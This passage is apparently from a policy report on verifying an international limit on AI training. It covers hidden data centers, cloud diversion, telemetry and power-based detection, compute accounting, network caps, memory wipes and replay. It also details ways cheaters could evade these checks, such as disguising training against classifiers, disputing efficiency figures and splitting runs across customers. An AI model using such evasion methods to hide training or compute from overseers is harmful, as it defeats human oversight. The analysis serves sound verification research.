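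The team considers it far more likely, at about 50%, that the deal will collapse or badly weaken by then. A state might therefore want hidden chips as insurance. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if the deal fails, the data centers built under it should be destroyed, so that both countries return roughly to where they were before. A hidden data center would survive this. But China would presumably also keep the declared chips it had owned before the deal, and the extra half million might not be worth much compared with those.

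### What secrecy costs

Chips are the easiest cost to estimate. Scher and colleagues use a 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100. At that price, 500,000 chips would cost $15.5 billion and 1.5 million would cost over $46 billion. By 2029, newer chips should provide the same computing power for less. A state could also withhold chips it had already bought, but it would lose their use in the open economy. A rich state could afford any of this. Its bigger problem would be buying more chips later, because auditors in the chip factories would check that all new production went to declared data centers.

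Power and cooling would be harder to disguise than a purchase. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so half a million would draw up to 350 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Newer chips use less electricity for the same work, but a program of this size would still need roughly the output of a power station, and almost all of that power would leave the building as heat. Heavy electricity use made inspectors suspicious at Al Tarmiya.

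Construction takes time as well as money. Large commercial data centers commonly take a year or more to build, with help from contractors and utilities that a secret project would have to avoid or swear to silence. Nobody can say with much confidence how much time secrecy would add. In Plan A, China starts to collect chips only a year before the deal. If it started construction at the same time, many of those chips might still be in storage when the deal took effect.

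Any of the people involved might talk. Defectors exposed both Iraq's magnets and Biopreparat. A reader in the AI Futures Project's LessWrong discussion guessed, without a model, that spies would have a better than 70% chance of uncovering a secret AI program under a stricter plan, in which governments dismantle the chip industry. Plan A predicts that the danger from insiders will grow because reliable lie detectors will exist before 2040. If so, a program whose staff kept it secret in 2030 might still be exposed by them in 2038.

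The hardware would also wear out. The same reader understood that most AI chips break after about five years, and he asked how a hidden program would replace them. His figure is also uncertain, since a chip's life depends on how hard it is run and how well it is cooled. But even if only half of the remaining chips failed every five years, a program that began with 500,000 in 2030 and replaced none would have 250,000 in 2035 and 125,000 in 2040. The declared data centers would be adding newer and faster chips over the same period, so the program's share of the world's computing power would fall much faster than its number of chips.

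A hidden data center has no customers for as long as the program exists, so its owner can't earn back the cost of about $15 billion by renting out computing power or answering requests, as the owner of a commercial one can. The owner must also pay for electricity and repairs every year. Diverting a declared data center sacrifices revenue too, but only from the diverted chips and only while the prohibited training lasts.

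In Plan A, a hidden AI program faces a further disadvantage that nuclear programs did not. By the mid-2030s, anyone in the scenario can use AI systems as good as top human experts, and a hidden program would benefit from using them for its research. Plan A predicts that this would be difficult because companies would monitor what people ask those systems to do. The program could run its own AI researchers on its own chips, but those chips would then be unavailable for training.

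### Finding ordinary data centers

Outsiders have already located some large data centers without the owners' help. Epoch AI, a research organization, maps American sites using public records and satellite images, and it continues to add new projects by the biggest technology companies. It acknowledges that its map has gaps, and some sites are so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI expects to find the largest sites more reliably because people write about them and they take up a lot of land. It warns that the many smaller sites, below 100 megawatts, could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

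The scenario's half million chips would need several times that much power, so a single building for all of them would be of a size that Epoch AI thinks people are likely to notice. Spreading the chips across many small clusters is so far a poor substitute, because the largest successful training run done that way reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

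However, Epoch AI's record is a poor guide to how often searchers would find a site that a government built to be hidden. Most of the companies it tracks have no reason to hide. They announce their projects, apply for permits and argue with neighbors about noise and water, which leaves public evidence that analysts use to decide where to point a satellite. A government that controlled its press could remove much of that evidence. It could also put the chips in a building that might plausibly use a lot of electricity for something else. No one has a list of the sites Epoch AI has missed, so its success rate is unknown even for ordinary data centers.

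Intelligence agencies have better tools, including thermal images, intercepted messages and informants, and they could concentrate on one country. But images can show a building without establishing what is inside, as with North Korea's waste stores and the Soviet germ-weapons plants. An unexplained hot building would be a good reason to ask for an inspection, though inspectors would still have to go in and count the chips.

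Epoch AI also points out that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it, or how much. This matters much less for a hidden data center than for a declared one, because under a rule like MIRI's the hidden data center's existence is already a violation.

### Would it take more than ten years?

Readers responded most sharply to the claim that a hidden program would need well over a decade. One reader on LessWrong worked out from the scenario that China's program would reach top-expert-dominating AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. Yet the deal takes full effect in early 2030, and in Plan A's version of an unrestrained race, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The reader asked why the hidden program should need more than ten years for work that would take one year in the race. This is a good question because Plan A requires AI companies to publish their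 research, so a secret program would have access to almost every new algorithm that the rest of the world discovered.

The team replied that computing power drives progress and the hidden program has very little of it. Published papers on better training methods would not give the program more chips. The team accepts that published algorithms would still help a cheater, which is one of the main reasons the scenario's governments try to improve AI mostly by adding declared chips, while holding back research into better algorithms.

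How convincing this is depends on how well they can hold that research back. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a program with one-thirtieth of a leading company's computing power could match the company's pre-deal capacity in just over three years, simply by using newly published methods. The gap would take thirteen years to close, from 2030 to 2043, only if the gain were about 30% a year.

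This rough arithmetic omits several factors that support Plan A's longer estimate. Some improvements work only on very large clusters. Others consist of huge collections of practice problems, or of software written for particular chips, and are harder to copy than an idea in a paper. The hidden program would also still have to complete the last stretch of research after it caught up. If progress were proportional to computing power, the program would need thirty years to do one year of a leading company's work. Plan A's thirteen years falls between that figure and the rough estimate, so it is less strange than it first looks, but it is very sensitive to the speed of algorithmic progress.

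Some readers doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress enough. One imagined overworked regulators in several countries arguing about whether a small improvement counted as dangerous, while companies quietly copied it. He did not think regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. With a twofold slowdown, the thirtyfold gap would close in about six years. A podcast host in the same discussion reported that a member of Plan A's team had agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because publishing research would not by itself remove enough of the incentive to do research.

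A sudden breakthrough would be a bigger threat than steady progress. By one common guess, a human brain performs about as many operations per second as a single H100, so half a million H100s would be ample if somebody discovered how to build AI that learned as efficiently as people do. When a reader raised this possibility in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team replied that researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that breakthroughs which work with far less computing power than the leading models use have been rare. This is a reasonable argument that such a discovery is unlikely, but the scenario also includes the caveat that if one were published, any hidden program would get it immediately and nobody could take it back.

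The reader who questioned the ten-year delay also suspected that the pause would eliminate the United States' entire lead. The team replied that this would be true only if nobody could detect a hidden program after China had finished collecting the chips. They think somebody would very likely find a program of this size later, and they are even more confident about the effect of better technology. By 2040, they expect lie detectors and new ways of checking AI work without exposing private data to make both countries confident that no hidden program exists. Neither is available in that form today, so the early 2030s would be the easiest years to hide one.

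### Stricter limits make hidden chips more valuable

Plan A's figures are reassuring partly because the hidden program, with 500,000 chips, has to compete with everyone else in the scenario, who can legally use 200 million. If governments had stopped AI development altogether, the hidden program would have no legal rivals to catch up with.

When a reader proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips, a member of the AI Futures Project replied that under Plan A, a secret program with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage over other countries. Under a complete shutdown, he wrote, it might gain a lot, because by 2040 it could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while everyone else made no progress.

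The reader was less worried, arguing that a state with a secretly built AI would still need factories, robots and data centers to turn it into military power, and that a sudden effort to build them would stand out in a world that had given up advanced computing. Under Plan A, these would already exist, and the state might only have to seize some of them. He also thought that governments that had just blown up their own chip-making machines would probably bomb a secret program if they found one.

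MIRI's draft is closer to the shutdown than to Plan A. A state with the scenario's 500,000 chips would pass the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over an hour. With 100,000 chips, 0.05% of Plan A's world total, it could complete a run a hundred times larger than that ceiling in 23 days. Inspectors enforcing such a limit would need to find more than 98.5% of the world's chips.

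## A commercial cloud: prohibited training among paying customers

A state that would struggle to hide half a million chips may have many more in its commercial data centers. Cloud companies rent computing power to customers who train models, answer users' requests, render films or run scientific simulations. The state could run its prohibited training among these jobs without building or buying anything.

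Suppose a state has declared a cloud campus of 100,000 H100-equivalents under an agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft bans only training runs above 10^24 FLOP and lets governments approve those just below, so some training on the campus is lawful. To establish a violation, inspectors who notice training there still have to show that a run was too large or that nobody had approved it.

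### Diverting a tenth of the campus

The table shows how much prohibited training the state could do by diverting part of the campus. The campus size, the diverted shares and the chip speed are all assumptions. Each chip is assumed to perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rating. The earlier tables used 50%, and the lower figure here is to allow for the inefficiency of a secret run on a shared site.

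| Share diverted | H100-equivalents | Time to pass 10^24 FLOP | Total after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 29 days | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5% | 5,000 | 5.8 days | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2.9 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 25% | 25,000 | 28 hours | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

With a tenth of the campus, the state would pass the limit in less than three days. After 90 days it would have used 31 times the permitted training compute, or roughly eight times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. If the chips ran half as efficiently, it would still pass the limit in less than six days. Even with 1% of the campus, the state could break the limit within a month, so inspectors could not dismiss small discrepancies.

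### What the state saves and what it pays

By using the campus, the state avoids the main requirements of a hidden data center, which are about $310 million for 10,000 H100s, a building with power and cooling, and a year or more of construction. It could start training as soon as the people who assign jobs to machines had freed enough machines.

The main expense of this route is lost rent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one of its cost estimates. At that price, renting out 10,000 chips for 90 days would bring in about $43 million, but the state would lose only about $1.4 million in rent by crossing the draft's limit. Even at several times this rate, 90 days of rent would be less than the price of the chips, which the state could rent out again afterwards. If the training used chips that were idle anyway,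 the state would pay little more than the cost of electricity.

On a fully booked campus, the operator would have to delay or turn away customers to make room for prohibited training. Those customers would not know about the training, so inspectors could compare their contracts and invoices with the operator's records. The operator could instead invent a customer to explain why the chips were busy, but that customer would need a payment history and someone to answer when an inspector called.

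Financial records are probably less useful for detecting diversion than for finding a hidden data center, because diversion involves no unusual purchases of AI hardware. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that banks flag such purchases and that governments compare them with customs records.

Fewer people would also know about diversion than about a hidden data center. In Baker and colleagues' list of staff who would have information about each kind of violation, builders, suppliers and finance staff appear only under hidden data centers. The state might even convince some of the cluster's managers that the secret project was an ordinary customer, but it could hardly deceive the researchers about what they were training. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, so diversion reduces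 the number of possible whistleblowers, but not to near zero.

### Who runs the cloud

Diversion is easiest when the state controls the operator, because it then bears the lost revenue itself and the staff who prepare records for inspectors work for the state.

A state using a private operator in its own country could order the company to cooperate, but that would let more people into the secret, some of whom might resent the order. It could instead rent the chips through a front company and tell the operator nothing, but inspectors could then look for suspicious jobs in the operator's records, which would be accurate except for the customer's identity.

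A foreign operator is harder for the cheating state to command, and the operator's own government may want to expose the cheating, but the operator may not ask its customers many questions. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, gained access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish account of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. American export rules kept such chips out of China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting them elsewhere. The deal was reportedly worth $100 million, and the chips were ordered only after the Indonesian operator had found its Chinese customer.

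INF Tech broke no training limit, since none exists, and it had no need to deceive its supplier. The case shows what an operator stands to gain from a large foreign customer. If each of those chips is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, the cluster could pass 10^24 FLOP in roughly five days at the efficiency assumed above.

### What an operator can see

An honest operator knows who pays for each cluster, how many chips the customer reserved and for how long. A customer who wants 10,000 connected chips for three months stands out, whatever name is on the contract. The operator can also measure power use and read the counters on its chips. In 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies use this access to keep records, verify what customers do and sometimes enforce the rules.

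Early studies showed that power use and chip activity could reveal the type of job, but mostly on machines whose users had no reason to disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected such classification to be difficult if a well-resourced state tried to defeat it. Researchers have since begun to test that.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips provide without slowing the customer's work, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, which included training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, distinguished training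 from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Training shows up in these readings because working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many operations as running the data through the model.

The classifier wrongly labeled other work as training about 3% of the time. If that rate held on the campus, 90,000 chips doing other work would produce about 2,750 false alarms at any moment. Watching each job for longer would remove some of these false alarms, but many jobs correctly labeled as training would still be lawful.

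Accuracy on ordinary jobs is also a poor guide to accuracy against deception. A version of the classifier trained only on undisguised jobs scored 97.6% on new undisguised ones. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised their training runs, its detection rate ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the disguise. They then improved the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds. The improved classifier recognized every disguise it had already seen and averaged about 95% on most new kinds. But when the evader knew how the classifier worked, the classifier recognized only 43% to 87% of new disguises.

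Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, partly because the chips have to exchange so much data. This favors inspectors because a prohibited run would use thousands of chips. But the experiments used at most eight, and nobody has shown that the result holds for 10,000 chips in a busy commercial cloud.

Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the readings are genuine. A customer who rents a machine does not control its hardware or operating system, so an honest operator can usually trust the counters, but a dishonest one could send inspectors false readings. Preventing this would require chips that protect the counters from tampering and sign the readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that these protections do not yet exist.

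Sensors outside the chips avoid part of this problem, because inspectors can own and seal them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test in which a probe recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing each on a classifier hardened against the other three. For three of the four disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training. This is encouraging for a single chip, but putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking on a campus with 100,000 of them.

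A meter on the whole building would be far cheaper. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using such a meter to detect the rhythm in power use as thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second. The method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. But the main training run in the simulation accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. The diverted run on the cloud campus would account for about a tenth, and lawful training would add its own rhythms. The method would probably do worse there, but estimating how much worse would require measurements from a real site.

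*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that telling training from inference depends on the two leaving different traces, and that the difference may shrink as their designs converge. For a cloud where some training is lawful, it may be better to check whether each job matches its description, and then whether the jobs together account for the chips' activity.

### Compute accounting

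Compute accounting is an attempt to answer the second question. Baker and colleagues describe several versions, of which the simplest works as follows:

1. The operator reports the large jobs, including the models, data and code.
2. Inspectors replay random parts of those jobs on computers that both sides trust, to confirm that the jobs ran as described.
3. They work out how many operations the jobs required.
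4. They divide this by the number of useful operations a chip can do in an hour. The answer is the number of chip-hours that the jobs should have taken.
5. They use electricity meters to count the chip-hours during which chips were active, and subtract the hours that the jobs explain.

The operator has no explanation for the remaining time. If that time is too short for a prohibited run, the data center passes. The inspectors do not need to classify every job, and if the trusted computers release only the results of the checks, the operator does not need to show its customers' secrets to foreign officials.

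Step 4 is the weak point because it depends on how efficiently customers' jobs used the chips. Over 90 days, the campus has 216 million chip-hours available. Suppose the meters show that chips were active for 180 million of them. The secret run used 21.6 million, and honest customers used the other 158.4 million for about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP of declared work. If inspectors know that the customers' jobs ran at 40% of the chips' rated speed, they will find that 21.6 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. But if the operator persuades them that the jobs reached only 35%, the declared work will appear to have needed 181 million chip-hours, enough to explain all the activity on the meters.

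A dispute over five percentage points would therefore be enough to conceal the run. According to Baker and colleagues, the share of a chip's capacity in use varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. A cloud is especially hard to judge because its customers write their own programs, some of them badly. If inspectors refused to accept low efficiency as an excuse, they would accuse honest operators. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators run jobs more efficiently, perhaps with compensation, but this seems more practical for a few large developers than for thousands of cloud customers.

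Another version uses electricity to estimate the number of operations directly. Kimpson and colleagues tested how well this works, using measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chip. An operation in a common 16-bit number format took between 1.1 and 2.2 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the numbers involved, so the same amount of electricity could power twice as many operations in one case as in another.

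Kimpson and colleagues used such measurements to calculate how much hidden computation a power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the machine could do in its declared 16-bit number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler, faster format. If the hidden work also used the 16-bit format, the figure was 66%. A cheater might not be able to reach these upper limits, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hides at least 41%. With the strictest extra checks they considered, which include replaying the declared work under known conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

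That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough. The chips in the diverted tenth of the campus run at 40% of their rated speed, so their useful work equals only about 4% of the campus's rated capacity. If the A100 results carried over to the campus, even the strictest version of the power check could not rule out the run.

Accounting for a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP would be harder still. A run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours on the assumptions used here, or 0.3% of the campus's available chip-hours in 90 days. Inspectors could rule out such a run only if the unaccounted-for chip-hours came to less than that. Baker and colleagues think sensors outside the chips are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a fairly large error. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to check this way, since a run that size would need about a third of the campus's chip-hours for the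 quarter.

#### Idle chips and split jobs

Clouds keep some capacity free for customers who arrive at short notice, so an honest operator may have thousands of chips switched on but barely used. Kimpson and colleagues found that an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had done shortly before, and a cheater could exploit that uncertainty. In their worst case, a cheater could hide the most work when declared jobs used about 42% of the machine, because a nearly idle machine has little declared work to mask the hidden work and a fully used one has no spare capacity. Requiring operators to switch off and seal the chips they are not renting out would reduce the uncertainty, but it would also make the cloud slower to serve new customers.

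A run could also be split so that it appears in the records as a hundred customers with 100 chips each. Each customer would reach about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, which is below the limit of 10^24, although together they would be far above it. The parts would still need to exchange data to train one model, so traffic between supposedly unrelated customers would be a warning sign. An operator can look for this traffic inside its own cloud, but not when the parts are in different companies' data centers. Rahman and Tajdari cite other researchers' argument that authorities could still detect this kind of splitting, but only if each cloud company can reliably tell which of its customers are training.

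Scher and Thiergart similarly warn that several clusters of, for example, 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Balancing the accounts at each site is less reassuring if every site is allowed a small amount of unexplained computing, because a state could combine those amounts across sites.

Replay requires a commercial cloud operator to keep customers' data until inspectors have chosen their samples, a burden that private research clusters do not have. Baker and colleagues estimate that the storage would add only around 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. Privacy is likely to be the greater obstacle, because some customers pay for services on the promise that the provider will keep none of their data. Baker and colleagues suggest letting small customers vouch for their own data, with identity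 checks on a sample of them to confirm that they are small. Customers who use AI chips for other purposes, such as simulations, would need separate checks or have to move to other chips.

### Rules that make operators check their customers

The United States has considered several rules that would require cloud companies to know who uses their chips. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from an executive order by President Joe Biden, which separately required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department has apparently never issued a final rule.

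Congress has since taken up a different approach, treating remote access to a chip more like exporting it. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use that could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. A statement from the office of Senator McCormick (2025), a Senate sponsor, gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent advanced chips in a third country, a deal for which the Commerce Department could require a license. The bill also covers users from Russia, Iran and North Korea.

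The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The Commerce Department separately issued its new restrictions on chips rented abroad as an interim final rule on November 16. Nvidia has told buyers that it will not supply companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, JPMorgan expects that enforcing the bill could require Asian cloud companies to verify their customers and obtain licenses.

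These measures would make another INF Tech deal harder, but their purpose is to restrict who may use American chips, not to limit training. A licensed customer could still train a model larger than the limit, and an American customer would not need a license. An agreement could borrow the identity checks and add a duty to report large training runs. These rules would help inspectors most where the operator is a private company or is in a country that wants the limit to work.

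These checks rely on the operator to police its customers, so they fail when the operator's own government is cheating. A state-owned cloud would have to report its owner, and a private one might be ordered to approve a false customer. However, Baker and colleagues point out that a cloud company or host government should notice a violation on its own machines sooner than foreign inspectors would, so if inspectors find a large prohibited run that neither has reported, the failure to report it could itself be evidence that they were involved.

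## An inference-only data center: what technical checks can rule out

Many of the difficulties in checking a commercial cloud arise because some customers train models lawfully. An agreement could avoid these difficulties at certain declared data centers by allowing them to run finished models but not train any. Any training at such a site would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to measure the size of a training run or check whether it was approved. Customers could not fine-tune models there, and developers would have to run their experiments elsewhere.

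Most of the proposed checks rely on a difference between how chips communicate during training and during inference. A large data center keeps its chips in racks, cabinets that now hold up to 72 chips joined by very fast internal links, and it usually runs many copies of a model at once. Each copy can answer requests without exchanging data with the others. During training, each copy processes its own share of the data and calculates changes to the model's parameters. The copies must then combine these changes before the next step, and the changes take up about as much data as the model itself.

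### Network limits

A network limit caps the data that can pass between groups of chips. Inspectors would set it high enough for requests and answers but far too low for training at a useful speed.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the gap between training and inference traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one training update is about 1.3 terabytes (TB), and each copy of the model would have to send and receive that much roughly every ten seconds, which is on the order of 100 gigabytes (GB) per second. A rack of 72 chips that only answers requests with the same model needs about 1.4 megabytes (MB) per second, roughly a hundred-thousandth as much.

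If inspectors capped each rack at 10 MB per second, sending one update of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours. A run that needed 10,000 such updates would take more than thirty years.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. When they trained small language models, traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes (GB) per second. Text inference used about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second, and video needed less because each clip took so long to compute. A cap of 1 MB per second therefore let all the inference through. A published training method that exchanges data much less often cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still far above the cap.

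The test used only four chips and models far smaller than those an agreement would cover. The monitoring software also ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that an average developer could falsify its readings. A real inspectorate would need limiters that the operator cannot alter, and it would have to secure the cables and check the servers for undeclared wireless equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has built a prototype limiter for individual trays of chips.

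Network limits are inexpensive and reveal little to inspectors. An engineering team can install the software version in a couple of weeks, and the traffic can stay encrypted because inspectors measure only its volume. The main practical problem is that loading a model onto the machines briefly exceeds the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing new models through a server that inspectors trust, which would confirm that each is on the approved list.

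Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes two further restrictions. The operator would divide its chips into "pods", each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. A router would send every request to a randomly chosen pod, and pods could not contact one another directly. Lucid, a start-up that develops verification methods, estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's biggest would then take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long.

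That figure is tentative because an AI research tool produced the supporting analysis and, when Lucid published the design in August 2026, nobody had built it or tried to defeat it. A cap ten times higher would reduce the penalty to about 35. Lucid recommends a cap of 125 MB per second for a rack of 72 chips to leave room for customers who send many images. That is much more than Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow between their servers.

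Lucid does not claim to prevent the training of models that fit inside one pod. This matters a lot under a low ceiling like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At the training speed Lucid assumes for a rack, about 2.9 × 10^17 operations per second, a single pod would pass 10^24 FLOP in around 40 days, and the cap on its external traffic would not slow it. Network limits are better suited to an agreement meant to prevent models larger than today's.

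Lucid's design would burden honest operators more than a simple cap would. AI systems now often search the web or run code while answering a request. Under the design, these tools would have to run outside the pod and return their results as a new request. Since that request might go to a different pod, it would have to include the whole conversation so far. Lucid thinks developers could adapt with modest changes, but it has not measured how much random routing would slow a busy service.

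Reinforcement learning weakens all checks based on network traffic, because it is mostly inference. The draft by Scher and colleagues still counts it as training, so the rules for an inference-only site would need to cover what happens to a model's answers as well as how the chips produce them.

### Clearing the memory

Each training step starts from the parameters that the last one left in memory. If inspectors could make the operator periodically erase everything and reload only approved models, any training in progress would be lost. This would reinforce a network limit, because at 10 MB per second, a rack erased every day could not send even one full update of a trillion-parameter model between erasures.

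The difficulty is proving that the memory is empty. The method in Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* fills it with numbers that leave no room for anything else. The inspectors send the machine a short starting value, from which it calculates enough numbers to occupy all its memory, each depending on earlier ones. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply. A machine that has stored the numbers can look them up in time, but one that has used the space for something else would have to recalculate them. Amodo's processor could perform about 40,900 of these calculations in a millisecond, so the inspectors would ask only for numbers that take at least 65,536 calculations to recreate.

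Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and cleared more than 1,900 of its 2,000 MB of working memory. It then took measurements on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled them up to estimate that clearing one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting disks.

Disks are much slower. Amodo filled a single 1 TB drive, which its maker rates at 4,000 MB per second. The write speed fell sharply after about the first 12 GB, and filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. Extrapolating from this one drive, Amodo estimates that a GB200 system with 15 TB of disk space could take more than 24 hours to fill, but notes that writing to several drives at once might shorten the time.

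People disagree about how much would remain uncleared. Amodo expects less than 1 GB if the machine runs a stripped-down operating system. A reader calculated from Amodo's table that a full rack would leave more than 100 TB uncleared, mostly reserve space inside the drives that ordinary software cannot reach. One of Plan A's authors replied that the racks don't need to contain disks. The operator could keep the disks outside and reload approved models over a fast link after each wipe, which would bring the time back to roughly 43 minutes. That seems a sensible answer to both problems, though it would require redesigning the racks and testing them.

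A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of an honest operator's machine time, and a 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%. Connected machines have to be cleared together, because data could otherwise move between them during the wipe. A site might therefore have to stop serving customers during each wipe, or split its machines into isolated sections and wipe them in turn. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to clear it. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about the operator's business, since they would see only meaningless numbers and a list of approved models.

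### Recording and replay

Replay is more intrusive because it examines the work itself. It should be easier at an inference-only site than in a mixed cloud, because a lawful computation at an inference-only site runs an approved model on a request and produces an answer. Another computer given the same model and request should produce the same answer.

This requires a record of what went in and out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a network tap on every cable between the chips and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data contains. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic. Weeks later, the inspectors can pick some hashes at random and require the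 operator to bring the matching data to a secure room for replay. The operator cannot substitute a more innocent-looking record, because its hash would be different.

Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors did something similar at the gate of a Soviet factory. They could X-ray departing containers large enough to hold a banned missile, but they did not monitor the work inside the factory.

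Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's upfront cost. Taps on the cables inside, which carry much more traffic, would cost about 0.2 to 1.5%, and inspectors would probably have to sample that traffic instead of recording all of it.

#### The chance of detection

Inspectors do not need to replay much. Let *s* be the share of recorded computations that they replay, chosen at random, and let *n* be the number of illicit ones. Each illicit computation escapes selection with probability 1 − *s*. If the choices are independent, all *n* escape with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one is

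1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

The table applies this to a site where inspectors replay one computation in 1,000.

| Illicit computations | Chance that inspectors replay at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

At that rate, replay would add only about 0.1% to the site's computing, or 1% if the replay computers were ten times less efficient. Inspectors also do not need more replays for a larger data center. If 3,000 randomly chosen computations all match their records, inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the site's records are false.

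Three thousand illicit computations would be harmless if each were the size of an ordinary answer. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A long answer of 10,000 tokens, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. Three thousand such answers take 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the draft's limit. A prohibited run would have to be split into hundreds of millions of pieces that small, and the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. This check works only if the inspectors cap the size of a single recorded computation.

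The formula also assumes that every illicit computation leaves a record. A tap at the boundary records only what crosses it, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly prevent covert work inside. The tap does make the results hard to get out, provided the operator cannot hide much information in ordinary traffic. To check for work that sends nothing out, inspectors would need taps inside the site, memory checks or the kind of compute accounting proposed for commercial clouds.

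#### Honest mismatches

Even when the operator is honest, running the same model twice can give slightly different answers, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The operator can make its software repeat calculations exactly, or record enough detail for inspectors to replay the original run. Both add work; Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has reported that exact repetition slowed its own training by about 5%. Lucid prefers a network limit without replay partly because of these difficulties.

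Even rare mismatches could become a diplomatic problem. At the replay rate in the table, a site that answered a billion requests a day would have a million of them replayed. If one honest replay in 100,000 failed, inspectors would face ten unexplained mismatches every day. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, Cankaya argues that the parties should first run the system long enough to learn what ordinary faults look like, and that they should agree in advance how an investigation would proceed. The operator would disclose more at each stage until the two sides could tell an error from a violation. Cankaya also notes that inspectors could re-examine old records with better software, so a cheater would have to deceive future checks as well as current ones.

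A successful replay shows that a program gives the recorded result, but not that the program is permitted. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest adding conditions. For an inference-only site, one suitable condition is that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. An operator that began serving a new model without one would have to say where the model came from, even if every replayed answer matched the record.

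### Whose computer does the replay

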